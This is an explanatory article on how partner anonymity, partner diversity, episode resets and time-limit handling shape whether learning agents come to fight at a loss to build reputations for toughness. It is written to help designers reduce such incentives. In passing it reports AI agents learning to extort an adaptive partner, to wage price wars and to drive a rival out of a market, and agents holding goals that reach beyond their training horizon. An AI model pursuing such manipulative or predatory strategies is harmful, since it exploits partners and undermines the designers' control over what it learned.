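# How partner anonymity, partner diversity and episode resets affect whether AI agents learn to build reputations

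## What reputation-seeking is and how training can teach it

Reputation-seeking means choosing an action partly for its effect on how later partners will treat the agent. A partner is any other agent it meets, whether opponent or collaborator. The behavior can be friendly, such as helping a stranger because others will hear of it, or hostile, such as fighting at a loss so that later opponents back down. Economists and biologists have long studied both forms in people and animals. AI agents that learn by trial and error among other agents can pick up either form, depending largely on how the designer sets up the training.

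In *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building*, Tingley and Walter (2011) studied the hostile form of reputation-seeking with students at Princeton. One player, the defender, faced a series of challengers who each chose whether to enter or stay out. A weak defender earned 300 points when a challenger stayed out, 160 for giving way to one who entered, and 70 for fighting. Fighting therefore lost a weak defender 90 points in that round. But later challengers could see how the defender had responded to earlier ones, and because one defender in three was strong and earned more by fighting, a weak defender who fought might be mistaken for a strong one. Deterring just one later challenger gained a weak defender 140 points, more than the fight had lost.

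With only one challenger, and so no later ones to deter, weak defenders chose to fight 8% of the time. With eight challengers, roughly half of them fought the first after some practice. One participant in a four-challenger game advised fighting the first three challengers and yielding to the last, when "no one's going to see the results of your action". These defenders accepted losses to build what Tingley and Walter call a reputation for resolve, or toughness, which is others' belief that someone who fought before will fight again.

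### Seeking a reputation and using one

Reputation-using, by contrast, means choosing an action based on what an agent knows about its partner's past, whether or not the agent also seeks a reputation itself. The Princeton challengers did this whenever they looked at a defender's history before deciding.

The two habits are hard to tell apart. When Ann helps Bob, who has a good name, she may be rewarding Bob or improving her own record. Engelmann and Fischbacher, in *Indirect reciprocity and strategic reputation building in an experimental helping game*, separated the motives by hiding half the players' records. Eighty people in Zurich played in groups of 16, in random pairs that changed every round. One of each pair, the donor, could give up 6 points to give the other 15. At any time, half the players had a public record of their last five decisions as donor, which was shown to the next donor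 paired with them. The other half had a private record that no other player saw. Midway through, the two halves swapped. The share of donors who helped was as follows.

| | Donor can see the recipient's record | Donor cannot see it |
|---|---|---|
| Donor's own record is public | 74% | 69% |
| Donor's own record is private | 37% | 32% |

Hiding the donor's record reduced helping by 37 percentage points, whether or not the recipient's record was visible. People did that part of their helping for their reputation. Hiding the recipient's record barely changed the average rate of helping, but it meant donors could no longer favor recipients with good records. Donors who could see records helped people with good ones more often, even when their own choices would stay private and so couldn't earn them a reputation.

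Twenty of the 80 players helped only while their record was public, and 12 of these showed no clear response to the recipient's record. In the larger group of players who helped at least twice as often when their record was public, those who ignored partners' records earned 1.23 times their session's average. Players who responded to partners' records but cared little about their own earned 0.69 times the average. In such a population, an algorithm that follows reward would presumably also learn to seek a good reputation while ignoring its partners' records, although the experiment involved no learning machines.

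People who train AI agents can make the same two changes. One is to hide an agent's identity from its partners. Nothing the agent does can then change how they treat it later, so it gains nothing from reputation-seeking. The other is to hide the partners' identities from the agent, which makes reputation-using impossible because the agent can't connect a partner to its past behavior. Identity masking, which means removing or scrambling the information agents use to recognize one another, normally does both at once, because every agent is also another agent's partner.

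### Two games

Most of what follows uses two small games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each side either cooperates or defects. The payoffs here come from *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026). Each cell lists the agent's payoff first and the partner's second.

| Prisoner's Dilemma | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
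| Agent defects | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Defecting earns one point more whatever the partner does, yet both sides do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Such a game is called a social dilemma. Reputation can sustain cooperation in it, for example when later partners cooperate only with agents whose record is clean. An agent that defects now then gains one point (2 instead of 1) but loses one point (0 instead of 1) with every later partner that refuses to cooperate with it. Two such partners make defecting a net loss, unless the agent discounts the future steeply.

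Chicken, which biologists call Hawk–Dove, is a contest in which each side prefers that the other yield, and both standing firm is the worst outcome. Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used these payoffs:

| Chicken | Partner plays dove | Partner plays hawk |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays dove | 0, 0 | −2, 5 |
| Agent plays hawk | 5, −2 | −10, −10 |

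Escalation is the bottom right cell, where both play hawk. In Chicken, the best response to a hawk is to play dove, since −2 is better than −10, whereas in the Prisoner's Dilemma the best response to defection is to defect. So if partners expect an agent to play hawk, they do best to play dove, which gives the agent 5 and makes a reputation for toughness worth some losses to build.

Agents that recognize each other can settle such contests without fighting. If two agents cannot tell each other apart, the only stable arrangement that treats them alike has each playing hawk with probability *p*. Hawk and dove must then have the same expected payoff, so 5(1 − *p*) − 10*p* = −2*p*, which gives *p* = 5/13. Both fight in about 15% of meetings, and each earns −0.77 on average. If they can recognize each other and one always yields, nobody fights and the average rises to 1.5. However, the one who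 yields gets −2 every time, which is worse than its average under anonymity. When Rachum and colleagues trained 300 groups of six agents, pairs did settle into fixed roles. Which agent dominated differed from group to group, and adding noise to the agents' view of whom they faced weakened the pattern.

Reputations can also provoke fights. The biologist Rufus Johnstone added onlookers to the Hawk–Dove game. They yield to an opponent that won its last contest and attack one that lost. Aggression went up in his model, because a win now brought both the prize and an easier next opponent. Many researchers had expected onlookers to reduce violence by avoiding dangerous rivals, according to Scientific American's *Eavesdropping Increases Violence Among Animals*. Baker, Dall and Rankin (2012), in *Kin Selection and the Evolution of Social Information Use in Animal Conflict*, extended the model to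 populations of relatives and again found that onlookers generally raised both aggression and escalation. The exceptions occurred only in the unusual case where fights did little harm, onlookers were very unreliable and relatedness was moderate.

The two results probably differ because the next opponent in Johnstone's model also knows how a contest ended, while in the trained groups only the two contestants learned anything from it. A hawk in those groups therefore could not impress anyone else.

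### How reward teaches an agent to invest in its record

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the agent's weights, the numbers in its neural network that determine its responses, so that actions followed by more reward become more likely. If fighting now tends to bring easier contests later, and the algorithm credits those later rewards to the earlier fight, the agent will fight more often, even though nobody programmed it to want to look tough.

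How far ahead the credit reaches depends on episode boundaries and discounting. Training is divided into episodes. The environment resets after each one, and rewards from the next episode normally do not count toward actions in the current one. Within an episode, a discount factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards, so a reward *t* steps away counts for γ^*t* of its face value. Ending episodes at random has the same effect. In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, Baker (2020) ended each training episode with probability 0.1 at every step, which is equivalent to an endless game with γ = 0.9, where a reward five steps away counts for 59% of its face value.

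A long horizon is not enough, though, because an agent gains from its record only if its partners respond to it. In Baker's Prisoner's Dilemma, selfish agents trained through self-play, against copies of themselves or other learners in the same position, ended up always defecting, even though the endless game has cooperative equilibria. Weis and colleagues found the same result when they trained learners only against each other. But a learner that trains against tit-for-tat, a fixed strategy that copies the partner's last move, learns to cooperate. Toughness should likewise earn an agent nothing among partners that never back down.

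### Four routes from past to future

An agent's past behavior can influence later partners, or the agent's own learning, in four ways: through memory the agents carry, names and records in the environment, the partners' learned weights, and an outer training loop that selects among learners.

Memory means the history an agent keeps within an episode, either as text or other data in its context or as the internal state of a recurrent network. The agents trained by Weis and colleagues played 100 rounds with one partner, received no label identifying it, and had to work out its strategy from its moves so far. This made them adaptable but also open to manipulation. The researchers took an agent that had learned to adapt to many fixed strategies, froze its weights, and trained a new agent against it alone. The new agent learned to extort it by steering its adaptation toward lopsided cooperation.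 In one version, the new agent's reward reached about 1.25, where steady mutual cooperation gives 1. This is a small-scale form of reputation-seeking, in which an agent's moves influence how the same partner treats it a few rounds later.

An agent can also remember what it has seen third parties do. In Baker's experiment, two of three agents, picked at random each step, played the Prisoner's Dilemma while all three watched. In a test, one agent only watched until the final step, then played a partner that always cooperated or always defected. Agents that had trained under random and partly hidden degrees of reward-sharing defected more against the defector, although they had never played it, which is a clear demonstration of reputation-using. Selfishly trained agents could watch the same game but did not learn to do this, so being able to observe others' behavior does not guarantee that an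 agent will use what it sees.

Names and records are part of the environment. With the public scores in Zurich, for example, a donor didn't need to remember the recipient or know their name, because the score summarized the relevant past. A name alone provides no such information unless somebody has stored what its owner did.

Partners' network weights can store this information. In the experiment of Rachum and colleagues, each episode was a single contest, and an agent observed only its opponent's index number. Only what training had written into the networks carried over from one contest to the next. Each agent still learned to play hawk against certain numbers and dove against others. When the researchers put two experienced agents among four untrained ones, the newcomers adopted the old pecking order among themselves with a median fidelity of 80%.

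These agents used reputations but probably did not seek them. Because each episode had only one contest, the algorithm credited an action only with that contest's reward and ignored its effect on what the opponent would learn. Some algorithms do account for the opponent's learning, and Rachum and colleagues suggest that these might teach agents to pursue rank deliberately.

Selection can favor actions with delayed benefits even when the learner has no foresight. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) introduced population-based training (PBT) in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*. PBT trains many learners in parallel and periodically overwrites the worst with copies of the best. A learner whose past actions have improved its present circumstances scores well and gets copied, whatever its discount factor. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj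 and Leike, 2020) tested this with an agent that played the Prisoner's Dilemma against its past self and counted only the present step's reward. Such an agent should defect, and basic learners did, but adding PBT could produce high rates of cooperation with the future self. The experiment did not involve reputations for toughness, but the same mechanism would favor them if a learner stayed among the same partners long enough to benefit from having frightened them.

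Episode resets affect memory because they clear the environment's state, and sometimes the agents' memory, between episodes. Identity masking affects names and records. The choice and turnover of partners affect what is stored in the partners' weights, and the outer loop's rules for scoring and copying agents affect selection.

The term "population-based" causes confusion because people also use it for training an agent among many partners. PBT in the strict sense does not require partners. Jaderberg and colleagues, for example, applied it to machine translation. Weis and colleagues used a varied partner pool (the set of agents from which a designer draws partners during training) but did not overwrite weak learners with strong ones. Each learner played half its episodes against another learner and half against a fixed strategy drawn at random.

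Partner diversity is how much the strategies in the pool differ, regardless of the pool's size, so a thousand copies of one strategy have no diversity. Designers often want diversity so that agents learn to work well with partners they have never met, which is called zero-shot coordination.

Each of these choices affects cooperation as well as toughness. In the Zurich experiment, hiding the donor's record removed the motive to build a reputation, but it also halved helping. A designer therefore has to ask which choices lower the reward for toughness and how much each one reduces cooperation.

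## Estimating how much a training setup rewards looking tough

Before training starts, a designer can estimate whether an agent that fights at a loss would earn the loss back from later partners. The calculation comes from a game economists devised to study price wars. A chain store has branches in several towns, and in each town a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If the rival opens one, the chain can share the market or start a price war that costs both of them money.

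In 1978 the economist Reinhard Selten showed that the chain should never fight if everyone knows its payoffs and the number of towns. In the last town there are no later rivals to deter, so the chain gives way. Everyone can foresee this, so fighting in the second-to-last town would deter nobody either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town. Economists call this the chain-store paradox because a real manager would probably fight the first few rivals, expecting that to deter the rest.

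Two papers from 1982, one by David Kreps and Robert Wilson and the other by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, resolved the paradox by making rivals unsure what kind of chain they face. Long's *Better Feared than Loved* (2015) explains that their models include a small chance that a player takes the same action every time, so a rival can't rule out that the chain always fights. Each fight makes that possibility more believable, so an ordinary chain can gain by fighting early. The Princeton game described above has the same structure, with one defender in three strong enough to prefer fighting.

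### When a fight pays for itself

In the Princeton game, a weak defender loses *c* = 90 points by fighting (it gets 70 instead of 160) and gains *G* = 140 points from each challenge it deters (300 instead of 160), assuming it would have yielded to that challenge.

The number of challenges that a fight deters depends on three more quantities. *H* is the expected number of later encounters, and *q* is the chance that the partner in any one of them knows about the fight. *D* is the fall in the probability of a challenge when a partner knows that the agent fought rather than yielded. Each later encounter then brings an extra *q* × *D* × *G* on average, and fighting pays when

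*q* × *H* × *D* × *G* > *c*.

With eight challengers, seven encounters follow the first fight. Suppose, for illustration, that the fight lowers each later challenge rate by 30 percentage points. If every later partner sees the record, the return is 1 × 7 × 0.3 × 140 = 294 points, more than three times what the agent gives up by fighting. Now suppose there is no public record, only the opponent remembers the fight, and the environment picks each partner at random from 19 others. Then *q* is 1/19 and the return is about 15 points, less than the agent gives up.

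| Setup (*D* = 0.3, *c* = 90) | *q* | *H* | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public record, eight challengers | 1 | 7 | 294 |
| Public record, four challengers | 1 | 3 | 126 |
| Public record, three challengers | 1 | 2 | 84 |
| One challenger only | – | 0 | 0 |
| Only the opponent remembers, 19 possible partners | 1/19 | 7 | 15 |
| The same, in a much longer episode | 1/19 | 100 | 221 |

In the last row, random pairing cuts the reward for toughness by a factor of 19 but doesn't remove it, and a fight breaks even once about 41 encounters follow it.

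The same steps work for other games. With the Chicken payoffs given earlier, an agent that plays hawk against a hawk scores 8 points less than one that yields (−10 instead of −2). If the partner switches from hawk to dove, an agent that plays dove gains 2 points and one that plays hawk gains 15. The right *G* therefore depends on what the agent plans to do later, so a designer should calculate it for the behavior that worries them.

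If training discounts later rewards, each later encounter should count at its discounted weight. At γ = 0.9, with one encounter per step, seven encounters count as 4.7 and the return falls from 294 to 197. Episodes that end at random reduce *H* in the same way.

The condition also assumes that one fight keeps its effect through all *H* encounters. The effect may end sooner, because the next partner who challenges forces the agent to fight again or lose its reputation. Suppose partners challenge an agent 70% of the time if it has yielded and 40% of the time if it has only fought, so that *D* is still 0.3. An agent that fights once and yields at the next challenge benefits from its record in about 2.4 of the seven encounters on average. The return is 102 points, barely above the cost. For a one-off fight, *H* should therefore count only the encounters until the record is likely to change.

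Of the five quantities, *D* is the hardest to know in advance. The payoffs fix *c* and *G*, the episode length sets *H*, and *q* depends on what agents can observe and remember. But *D* depends on how partners behave, so a designer has to measure it. One way is to run the game twice from the same saved state, making the agent fight in one run and yield in the other, and compare how often partners challenge it afterward. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, made a similar comparison with pricing agents. They copied a running market, forced one seller to cut its price in the copy only, and gave both versions the same random draws, so a difference in the rival's behavior could be traced to the cut.

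Changing *H* can also change *D*. *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals* (Dilmé and Kolb, 2025) analyzes a chain-store game in which outside news about the defender's true type keeps arriving. A longer game gives the defender more reason to build a reputation, but it also gives challengers more chances to learn that type, which makes a false reputation harder to keep. Very long games can still lead to full deterrence, but they don't always.

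### What people did in the same game

Tingley and Walter ran their game with either four or eight challengers to test how much the game's length matters. Everyone knew the number in advance, and each defender played the whole sequence four times. In equilibrium, weak defenders with eight challengers should always fight the first three and then yield more and more often. With only four challengers, they should sometimes yield from the start.

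The equilibrium also has 36% of challengers entering in the later rounds if they have seen the defender fight and never yield, while all of them enter once a defender has yielded. That makes *D* equal to 0.64, and 0.64 × 140 is 90 points. The gain from a single later challenger exactly offsets the points lost by fighting, so a weak defender in this phase is indifferent between fighting and yielding.

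Halving the number of challengers had little of the expected effect. In both versions, most weak defenders gave way to the first challenger, fought more often in the middle rounds, and gave way again at the end. The clearest difference at the start was the opposite of the one predicted, as weak defenders fought the first challenger 24 percentage points less often in the longer game. Challengers also entered more often than predicted. Over 80% of first challengers entered in the four-challenger game, against a predicted 36%, and the great majority entered in the eight-challenger game, where none were predicted to. By the third round, however, challengers were less likely to enter against a defender who had never given way. In both versions, defenders who fought the first challenger earned less in that round and more in the later ones.

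The break-even condition helps explain why people still fought so much in the shorter game. The first fight pays if *D* is above 0.09 with seven later challengers, and above 0.21 with three. Shortening the game therefore changes whether the first fight pays only if *D* is between those values, which means partners respond rather weakly to the record. The condition does not explain why people fought the first challenger less in the longer game.

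Removing all the later challengers made a much larger difference, since weak defenders in the one-challenger game fought only 8% of the time. This suggests that shortening a training episode will do little to reduce fighting if it still contains several encounters and partners can see what happened in the earlier ones. The experiment had no version with two or three challengers, so it doesn't show at what number fighting starts to decline. Students may also have brought habits from outside the laboratory that a newly initialized network would lack.

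Experience brought people closer to the theory in the early rounds but not in the late ones. Over the four repetitions, weak defenders learned to fight early challengers more often. One explained the benefit of doing so and added, "It took a while to figure out." Yet they kept fighting until the second-to-last round, longer than the equilibrium justified. In an earlier experiment by Jung, Kagel and Levin with eight challengers, half of the inexperienced weak defenders who had not yet yielded also fought in the second-to-last round.

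Tingley and Walter suggest that people got little feedback about late mistakes because those mistakes lost them few points. The payoffs support this. If fighting in the second-to-last round lowers the chance of a final challenge by 50 percentage points, the player gains 70 points on average but loses 90. That net loss of 20 points is hard to notice when the result of a single round can vary by more than 200.

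People also differed widely. Nearly half of the defenders never tried to build a reputation, and several said they always took the option that paid 160. An average fight rate of 50% can therefore come from a group where half the members nearly always fight and half nearly always yield. The same split could occur across training runs that differ only in their random seed.

### When others watch the fight

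In Rufus Johnstone's version of Hawk–Dove, every player has a reputation to protect, whereas only defenders had one in the Princeton game. Two animals compete for a prize worth *V*. If both play hawk, each wins half the time and the loser suffers an injury of size *L*, which is greater than *V*. If both play dove, one gets the prize at random and neither is hurt. A hawk always takes the prize from a dove. The same two animals never meet twice, so neither gains by intimidating the other for a future contest.

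Some animals always play hawk, some always play dove, and the rest are the onlookers described earlier, who yield to recent winners and attack recent losers. Scientific American quotes Johnstone as writing that a winner's advantage in its next contest "effectively adds to the value of the contested resource".

The equilibrium formulas that Baker and colleagues restate show how much looking tough adds to the value of a win. If the injury cost is 1 and the prize is 0.75, onlookers make up 21% of the population. A hawk that won its last contest takes the full 0.75 from an onlooker, while a hawk that lost gets a fight worth −0.125 on average. The difference is 0.875. Since 21% of opponents are onlookers, a win adds about 0.19 to the hawk's expected payoff in the next contest, a quarter of the prize. In the break-even condition, *q* is 0.21, *H* is 1 because onlookers consider only the last contest,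 *D* is 1 because they always respond to it, and *G* is 0.875.

| Equilibrium when *V* = 0.75 and *L* = 1 | Without onlookers | With onlookers |
|---|---|---|
| Always play hawk | 75% | 75% |
| Always play dove | 25% | 4% |
| Onlookers | – | 21% |
| Choices that are hawk | 75% | 86% |
| Meetings in which both play hawk | 56% | 72% |
| Average payoff per meeting | 0.094 | 0.015 |

Onlookers replace doves, which never play hawk, and leave the share of pure hawks unchanged. Because onlookers play hawk half the time, escalation rises and most of the average payoff disappears. Onlookers avoid some fights by yielding to recent winners, who are more likely to be hawks, but this reduces the share of meetings that escalate only slightly, to 72% from the 73% expected if hawk choices were spread at random across meetings.

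Baker and colleagues added relatedness, so animals meet others with the same inherited strategy more often than by chance. With high relatedness, doves take over and fighting stops, because a strategy that fights its own copies does badly. At lower levels, onlookers usually still increase fighting. The rare exceptions noted earlier occur at moderate relatedness, and only when injuries are mild and onlookers are very unreliable. With such mild injuries, a population without onlookers would be mostly hawks. Onlookers who are nearly guessing play hawk about half the time, so aggression falls when they replace enough hawks.

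A similar effect might arise in training when an outer loop copies successful learners and the copies often play each other. Ordinary self-play is different because the algorithm usually credits each agent only with its own reward, however similar its opponent is.

A more general reason for an audience to reduce fighting is that a win can reveal real strength. In Johnstone's model, two hawks are equally likely to win, so a victory is not evidence of fighting ability. *Social Eavesdropping* (Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt, 2007) instead models animals that vary in strength. The stronger animal wins every fight, and fights between closely matched animals are more damaging. In each group of three, two animals fight while the third watches. A weak animal does better to avoid one it has seen win, and this outweighs the extra value of winning. Onlookers therefore reduce aggression in this model,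 except when all animals are equally strong.

Identical copies of one network are presumably more like the animals in Johnstone's model, since luck or position decides most contests between them. In a pool of agents with very different abilities, a public record of wins could lead weaker agents to avoid fights they would lose. The two models predict opposite effects of an audience, so a designer should check how well past wins predict future ones before deciding whether an audience makes matters worse.

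An audience can also penalize restraint. In Long's model, two rivals share a surplus according to how tough observers believe each of them to be, and any fight destroys the current surplus. If observers learn only from who wins, the less feared rival may attack to prove them wrong. If rivals know their own strength, observers also learn from the choice to fight, and the more feared rival may attack as well because observers would take peace as a sign of weakness. An agent that stayed peaceful when provoked may therefore have a worse reputation than one that was never challenged, so a designer measuring *D* should use as the comparison an agent that had the chance to fight and declined it.

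### When partners have to pay for information

So far, partners have learned about past fights without giving up any payoff. *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* (Berger and De Silva, 2021) models a passerby who can take an owner's property or leave it alone, and an owner who can fight back or yield. The passerby can first check whether the owner is tough or weak, and then take only from weak owners, but checking lowers the passerby's payoff.

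Suppose the property is worth 1 point, a fight takes 1 point from each side, and checking takes 0.2 points from the passerby. Checking is better than always taking only if more than 20% of owners are fighters, because it saves the passerby 1 point whenever the owner would have fought. It is better than never taking only if more than 20% are yielders, because it gains the passerby 1 point whenever the owner would have yielded. Passersby therefore shouldn't check when nearly all owners are alike. Owners gain from fighting only if passersby who check outnumber those who take regardless.

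This makes deterrence fragile. If every owner is ready to fight, passersby waste money by checking, so they stop checking and leave property alone. Owners who would yield then face no penalty, and their numbers can grow unnoticed until taking is worthwhile again. The only evolutionarily stable state, one that a few individuals with a different strategy cannot upset, is for every passerby to take and every owner to yield.

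Berger and De Silva nevertheless found that deterrence can last when passersby learn only the owner's last action. If checking lowered payoffs much less than fighting did, the population moved from most starting points toward a range of states in which passersby leave property alone and many owners are ready to fight. Small disturbances did not push it out of that range. The population needs passersby who check to get there, because they make fighting worthwhile, but in the simplified model they die out once nearly everyone respects property. In a simulation with 10,000 agents, about 70% of passersby ended up never taking property and about 20% kept checking.

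Deterrence worked less well when passersby could see many of an owner's past actions. Owners then did best by fighting just often enough to count as tough, which in one simulation meant 40% of the time. Most came to fight at about that rate, and they became so alike that passersby no longer benefited from checking and stopped. Owners who yielded then returned, followed by passersby who took everything. As the researchers lengthened the visible history, owners' average payoffs fell slowly and then collapsed at a critical length.

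The model implies that a longer public history does not necessarily increase the reward for toughness in a training setup. If agents have to use a step or a query to look up a partner's record, *q* depends on whether they find the lookup worthwhile, and they may stop checking once all their partners behave alike. The exact tipping points probably won't carry over, because the simulated agents copied the strategy with the highest average wealth among their friends instead of learning by gradient updates.

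In the model, the number of fights is also a poor measure of toughness, because fights are rare both when deterrence works and when it collapses. When deterrence works, many owners would fight if provoked, but almost nobody takes from them. When it collapses, owners yield instead of fighting, and agents have stopped rewarding toughness.

### Incentives that learners miss or overshoot

A learning algorithm may not learn to fight even when the break-even condition shows that fighting would leave the agent better off. Tran and Yu found a clear case of this. They used reinforcement learning to train small language models to set prices against a scripted rival that cheated by undercutting them. A price war would have reduced the models' profit for a while, but it would have deterred the cheating and left them better off overall. The models did not learn to start one in any run. They rarely tried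 a price war, so the algorithm had almost nothing to reinforce, and they learned to match the rival's cuts instead.

When the researchers forced price wars into training, the models learned to wage them, but in three of four runs they did so only in situations similar to the forced ones. Tabular Q-learners, simple algorithms that keep a table of the estimated value of each action in each situation, try every action during training and found the price war without such help, though slowly. Since both had the incentive, this suggests that the models failed because they explored too little.

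Learning agents can sometimes find delayed rewards more easily. In *Algorithmic Predation*, Pieroth, Petersen and Bichler (2025) trained three simulated firms in a four-round market. In one case, a firm with much lower costs than its rivals set prices close to its own cost, drove a rival out by the third round, and then raised its prices. The pattern appeared across a range of cost advantages and with two learning algorithms. The firm learned to give up profit early and recover it later, although it gained by removing a competitor rather than by building a reputation.

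The market's design may explain why this was easier to learn. Each small price cut won a few more customers for the next round, so the firms could improve in small steps. Deterrence often doesn't reward small steps, because a single fight may bring no benefit unless partners already pay attention to records. Untrained partners probably don't, so *D* is close to zero at the start of training, whatever its value would be among experienced agents.

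Partners can also seem to respond strategically when they have only learned a routine. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners that settled on high prices. When the researchers forced one agent to undercut for a single period, its partner's price dropped and then both prices recovered. The undercut lost money in 92% of pairs, as it would if the partner were punishing it, but a forced price increase set off the same drop in nearly all pairs. The researchers also calculated the exact best plan of price changes against the same partner, and it would have earned an agent 17.5% more on average. The agents had settled into a routine without trying the more profitable alternatives.

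Tran and Yu describe Q-learners in a similar pricing game as punishing, because the partner reacts to a price cut and the cut is unprofitable. By that definition, the drop in price counts as punishment whatever produces it. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso require a response that makes even the best deviation unprofitable. A response to one forced action may reflect a routine that two agents happened to learn together, so for the break-even estimate it is better to measure *D* with several kinds of provocation and with partners from other training runs.

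Learners can also end up tougher than the incentive justifies. The Princeton students kept fighting when too few challengers remained for deterrence to make up for the losses from fighting. An algorithm may do the same if its losses in late rounds are small compared with the noise in its rewards. This is even more likely if the agent can't observe how many encounters remain. It then has to learn one response for all rounds, and may fight in the last round because fighting earned more on average. Successful deterrence can hide the problem, since an agent that is rarely challenged gets few rewards or penalties for how it responds to challenges.

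The estimate therefore needs updating during training. A designer can save copies of the partners at intervals, measure *D* against each set, and compare the resulting return with the agent's actual rate of costly fighting. If the return rises above *c* while the agent still yields, the agent may not have learned yet that fighting is worthwhile, and it could start fighting later if its exploration or partners change.

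## Deciding where episodes end and what survives a reset

The simplest way to lower *H*, the number of later encounters in the break-even condition, is to end episodes sooner. But a reset reliably removes the incentive to look tough only if nothing relevant carries over and rewards earned after the reset don't count toward earlier actions. Either safeguard should be enough in theory, because a fight deters nobody if later partners never learn about it, and a later benefit can't reinforce the fight if it never enters the agent's reward. However, either safeguard can fail in ways that are hard to notice, so it is safer to use both.

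The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Two concepts of an "episode"* (2023), warns that the word can mean two different things. An "intuitive" episode is a natural unit that the designer chooses to call an episode, such as one game of chess. The "incentivized" episode is the span over which training penalizes a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions. Suppose the designer calls each day an episode, and each day an agent can either take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent. If training pushes the agent to give, the incentivized episode is longer than a day.

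Carlsmith also points out that an agent can learn goals that extend further into the future than training rewarded, as long as those goals do well enough during training. So even if a reset stops training from rewarding toughness, the agent may still be tough.

### Episode length and random endings

With the Princeton payoffs, a public record and *D* = 0.3, a past fight is worth 42 points in each later encounter. The agent gave up 90 points to fight, so it comes out ahead only if *H*, the expected number of later encounters, exceeds 90/42, or about 2.1. If the episode ends with probability *s* after each encounter, *H* is (1 − *s*)/*s*. This falls below 2.1 once *s* is above roughly 0.32, when episodes average fewer than about three encounters. A stopping chance of 0.1, the value Baker used at each step, gives *H* = 9 and a return of 378 points, more than four times the 90 points the agent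 gave up.

The threshold depends heavily on how strongly partners respond to the record.

| *D* | *H* needed for a fight to pay | Stopping chance that removes the incentive | Longest fixed episode in which the first fight doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.4 | above 0.13 | 7 encounters |
| 0.3 | 2.1 | above 0.32 | 3 encounters |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | above 0.44 | 2 encounters |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | above 0.58 | 1 encounter |

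Discounting lowers the required stopping chance. With γ = 0.9 per encounter and *D* = 0.3, a stopping chance of about 0.24 is enough. But setting *s* just above the threshold is risky, because *D* can rise during training as partners learn to read records. If *D* rises from 0.3 to 0.5, a stopping chance of 0.35 no longer removes the incentive.

When an agent gains by fighting also depends on whether the episode's ending is fixed or random. In a fixed episode of eight encounters, *H* drops from 7 to 0, so at *D* = 0.3 an agent gains by fighting in the first five encounters but not in the last three. With a random ending, *H* is the same at every encounter, so an agent that gains by fighting in one encounter gains by fighting in all of them, and there is no final stretch in which it learns to yield.

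A fixed ending produces this change in behavior only if the agent can tell how much time is left. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) trained agents on a small grid with two goals, worth 50 and 20 points. Each move subtracted 1 point, and the episode ended after three steps. An agent that could see the remaining time stayed put when it could not reach a goal. An agent that could not see it kept walking toward the nearest goal and lost points on moves that could no longer earn it anything. An agent that fights in the last round to deter future partners makes the same kind of mistake, because no more partners will arrive.

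Hiding the clock can discourage fighting if episodes are short, because the agent then judges fighting by its average result. In a fixed episode of five encounters, an average of two others follow each encounter, just below the 2.1 needed at *D* = 0.3. An agent with a clock would still gain by fighting the first challenger, because four more follow. With eight encounters the average is 3.5, so an agent without a clock has reason to fight throughout. This rough calculation assumes that challenges are equally likely in every round and that the agent can't remember and count its encounters. Pardo and colleagues note that elapsed time is as good as a clock when the limit never changes.

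### Termination and truncation

Shortening an episode may not shorten the horizon, because of how training code handles time limits. Many algorithms judge an action by estimating the value of the situation it led to, meaning the discounted reward the agent can expect from there on. When an episode ends, the code has to assign a value to whatever would have come next.

*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used software library for training environments, in which an episode can end in two ways. If it terminates, because the agent has succeeded or failed, the later value is zero. If it is truncated, because time ran out, the algorithm uses its estimate of the final situation's value, as if the agent could have continued. In the paper's example, a race stops after a set number of laps. If the finish is a termination, a car can cross the line about to crash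 without penalty. If the finish is a truncation, the agent learns to drive as though the race went on.

Pardo and colleagues found a large effect of this kind in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. An agent that could see a real deadline learned to throw itself forward and fall as time ran out, which gained it some distance. Another agent trained in episodes of only 200 steps, but its algorithm counted the estimated value of future rewards at each time-out. That agent learned to hop for at least a million steps.

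Suppose a designer cuts episodes to three encounters because the first fight then returns only 84 points. That figure is correct if the third encounter terminates the episode. If the code truncates the episode instead, the estimate for the final situation can include the value of having a tough record, which the algorithm has learned from earlier encounters in other episodes. With γ = 0.9 per encounter, *H* is then 9 and the return is 378, the same as if the episode had never ended. This can happen even if no partner after the reset sees the record. The argument is based on the update rule, not on an experiment on reputations, but it applies to ordinary code because Gymnasium's standard time-limit tool truncates episodes.

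A recent code library, *rl-triton* (2026), keeps the same distinction. Both kinds of ending stop later rewards from flowing back into the previous episode, but a truncated episode still receives a continuation value. The library's description also points to a possible bug. Training code often stores episodes one after another, so the entry after a truncated step belongs to the next episode. Using that entry as the continuation value would wrongly credit the agent's last action with the next episode's expected rewards. If the agent's record survived the reset, those rewards would depend partly on how tough the agent had looked.

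A designer who wants a short horizon should therefore mark the last encounter as a termination and let the agent see the remaining time.

### Memory that outlasts the episode

Resetting the environment doesn't necessarily clear what agents remember. In *VLRLA* (2026), a model controlling a robot arm was told to put a power adapter "into the plate", but there was a green plate and a yellow one, and the model wasn't told which one earned a reward. After each episode it received the reward as an input, and over 44 runs its success rate rose steadily from the second episode on. The objects went back to their starting places between episodes, but the model kept the earlier result in memory.

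In this experiment the memory was about plates. A partner with the same ability could remember that an agent had fought, so *q* would stay above zero even if the public scoreboard were cleared. To erase such memories, a designer has to clear each partner's recurrent state, conversation history and stored notes as well as the environment's records. Partners that keep learning can still store reputations in their weights.

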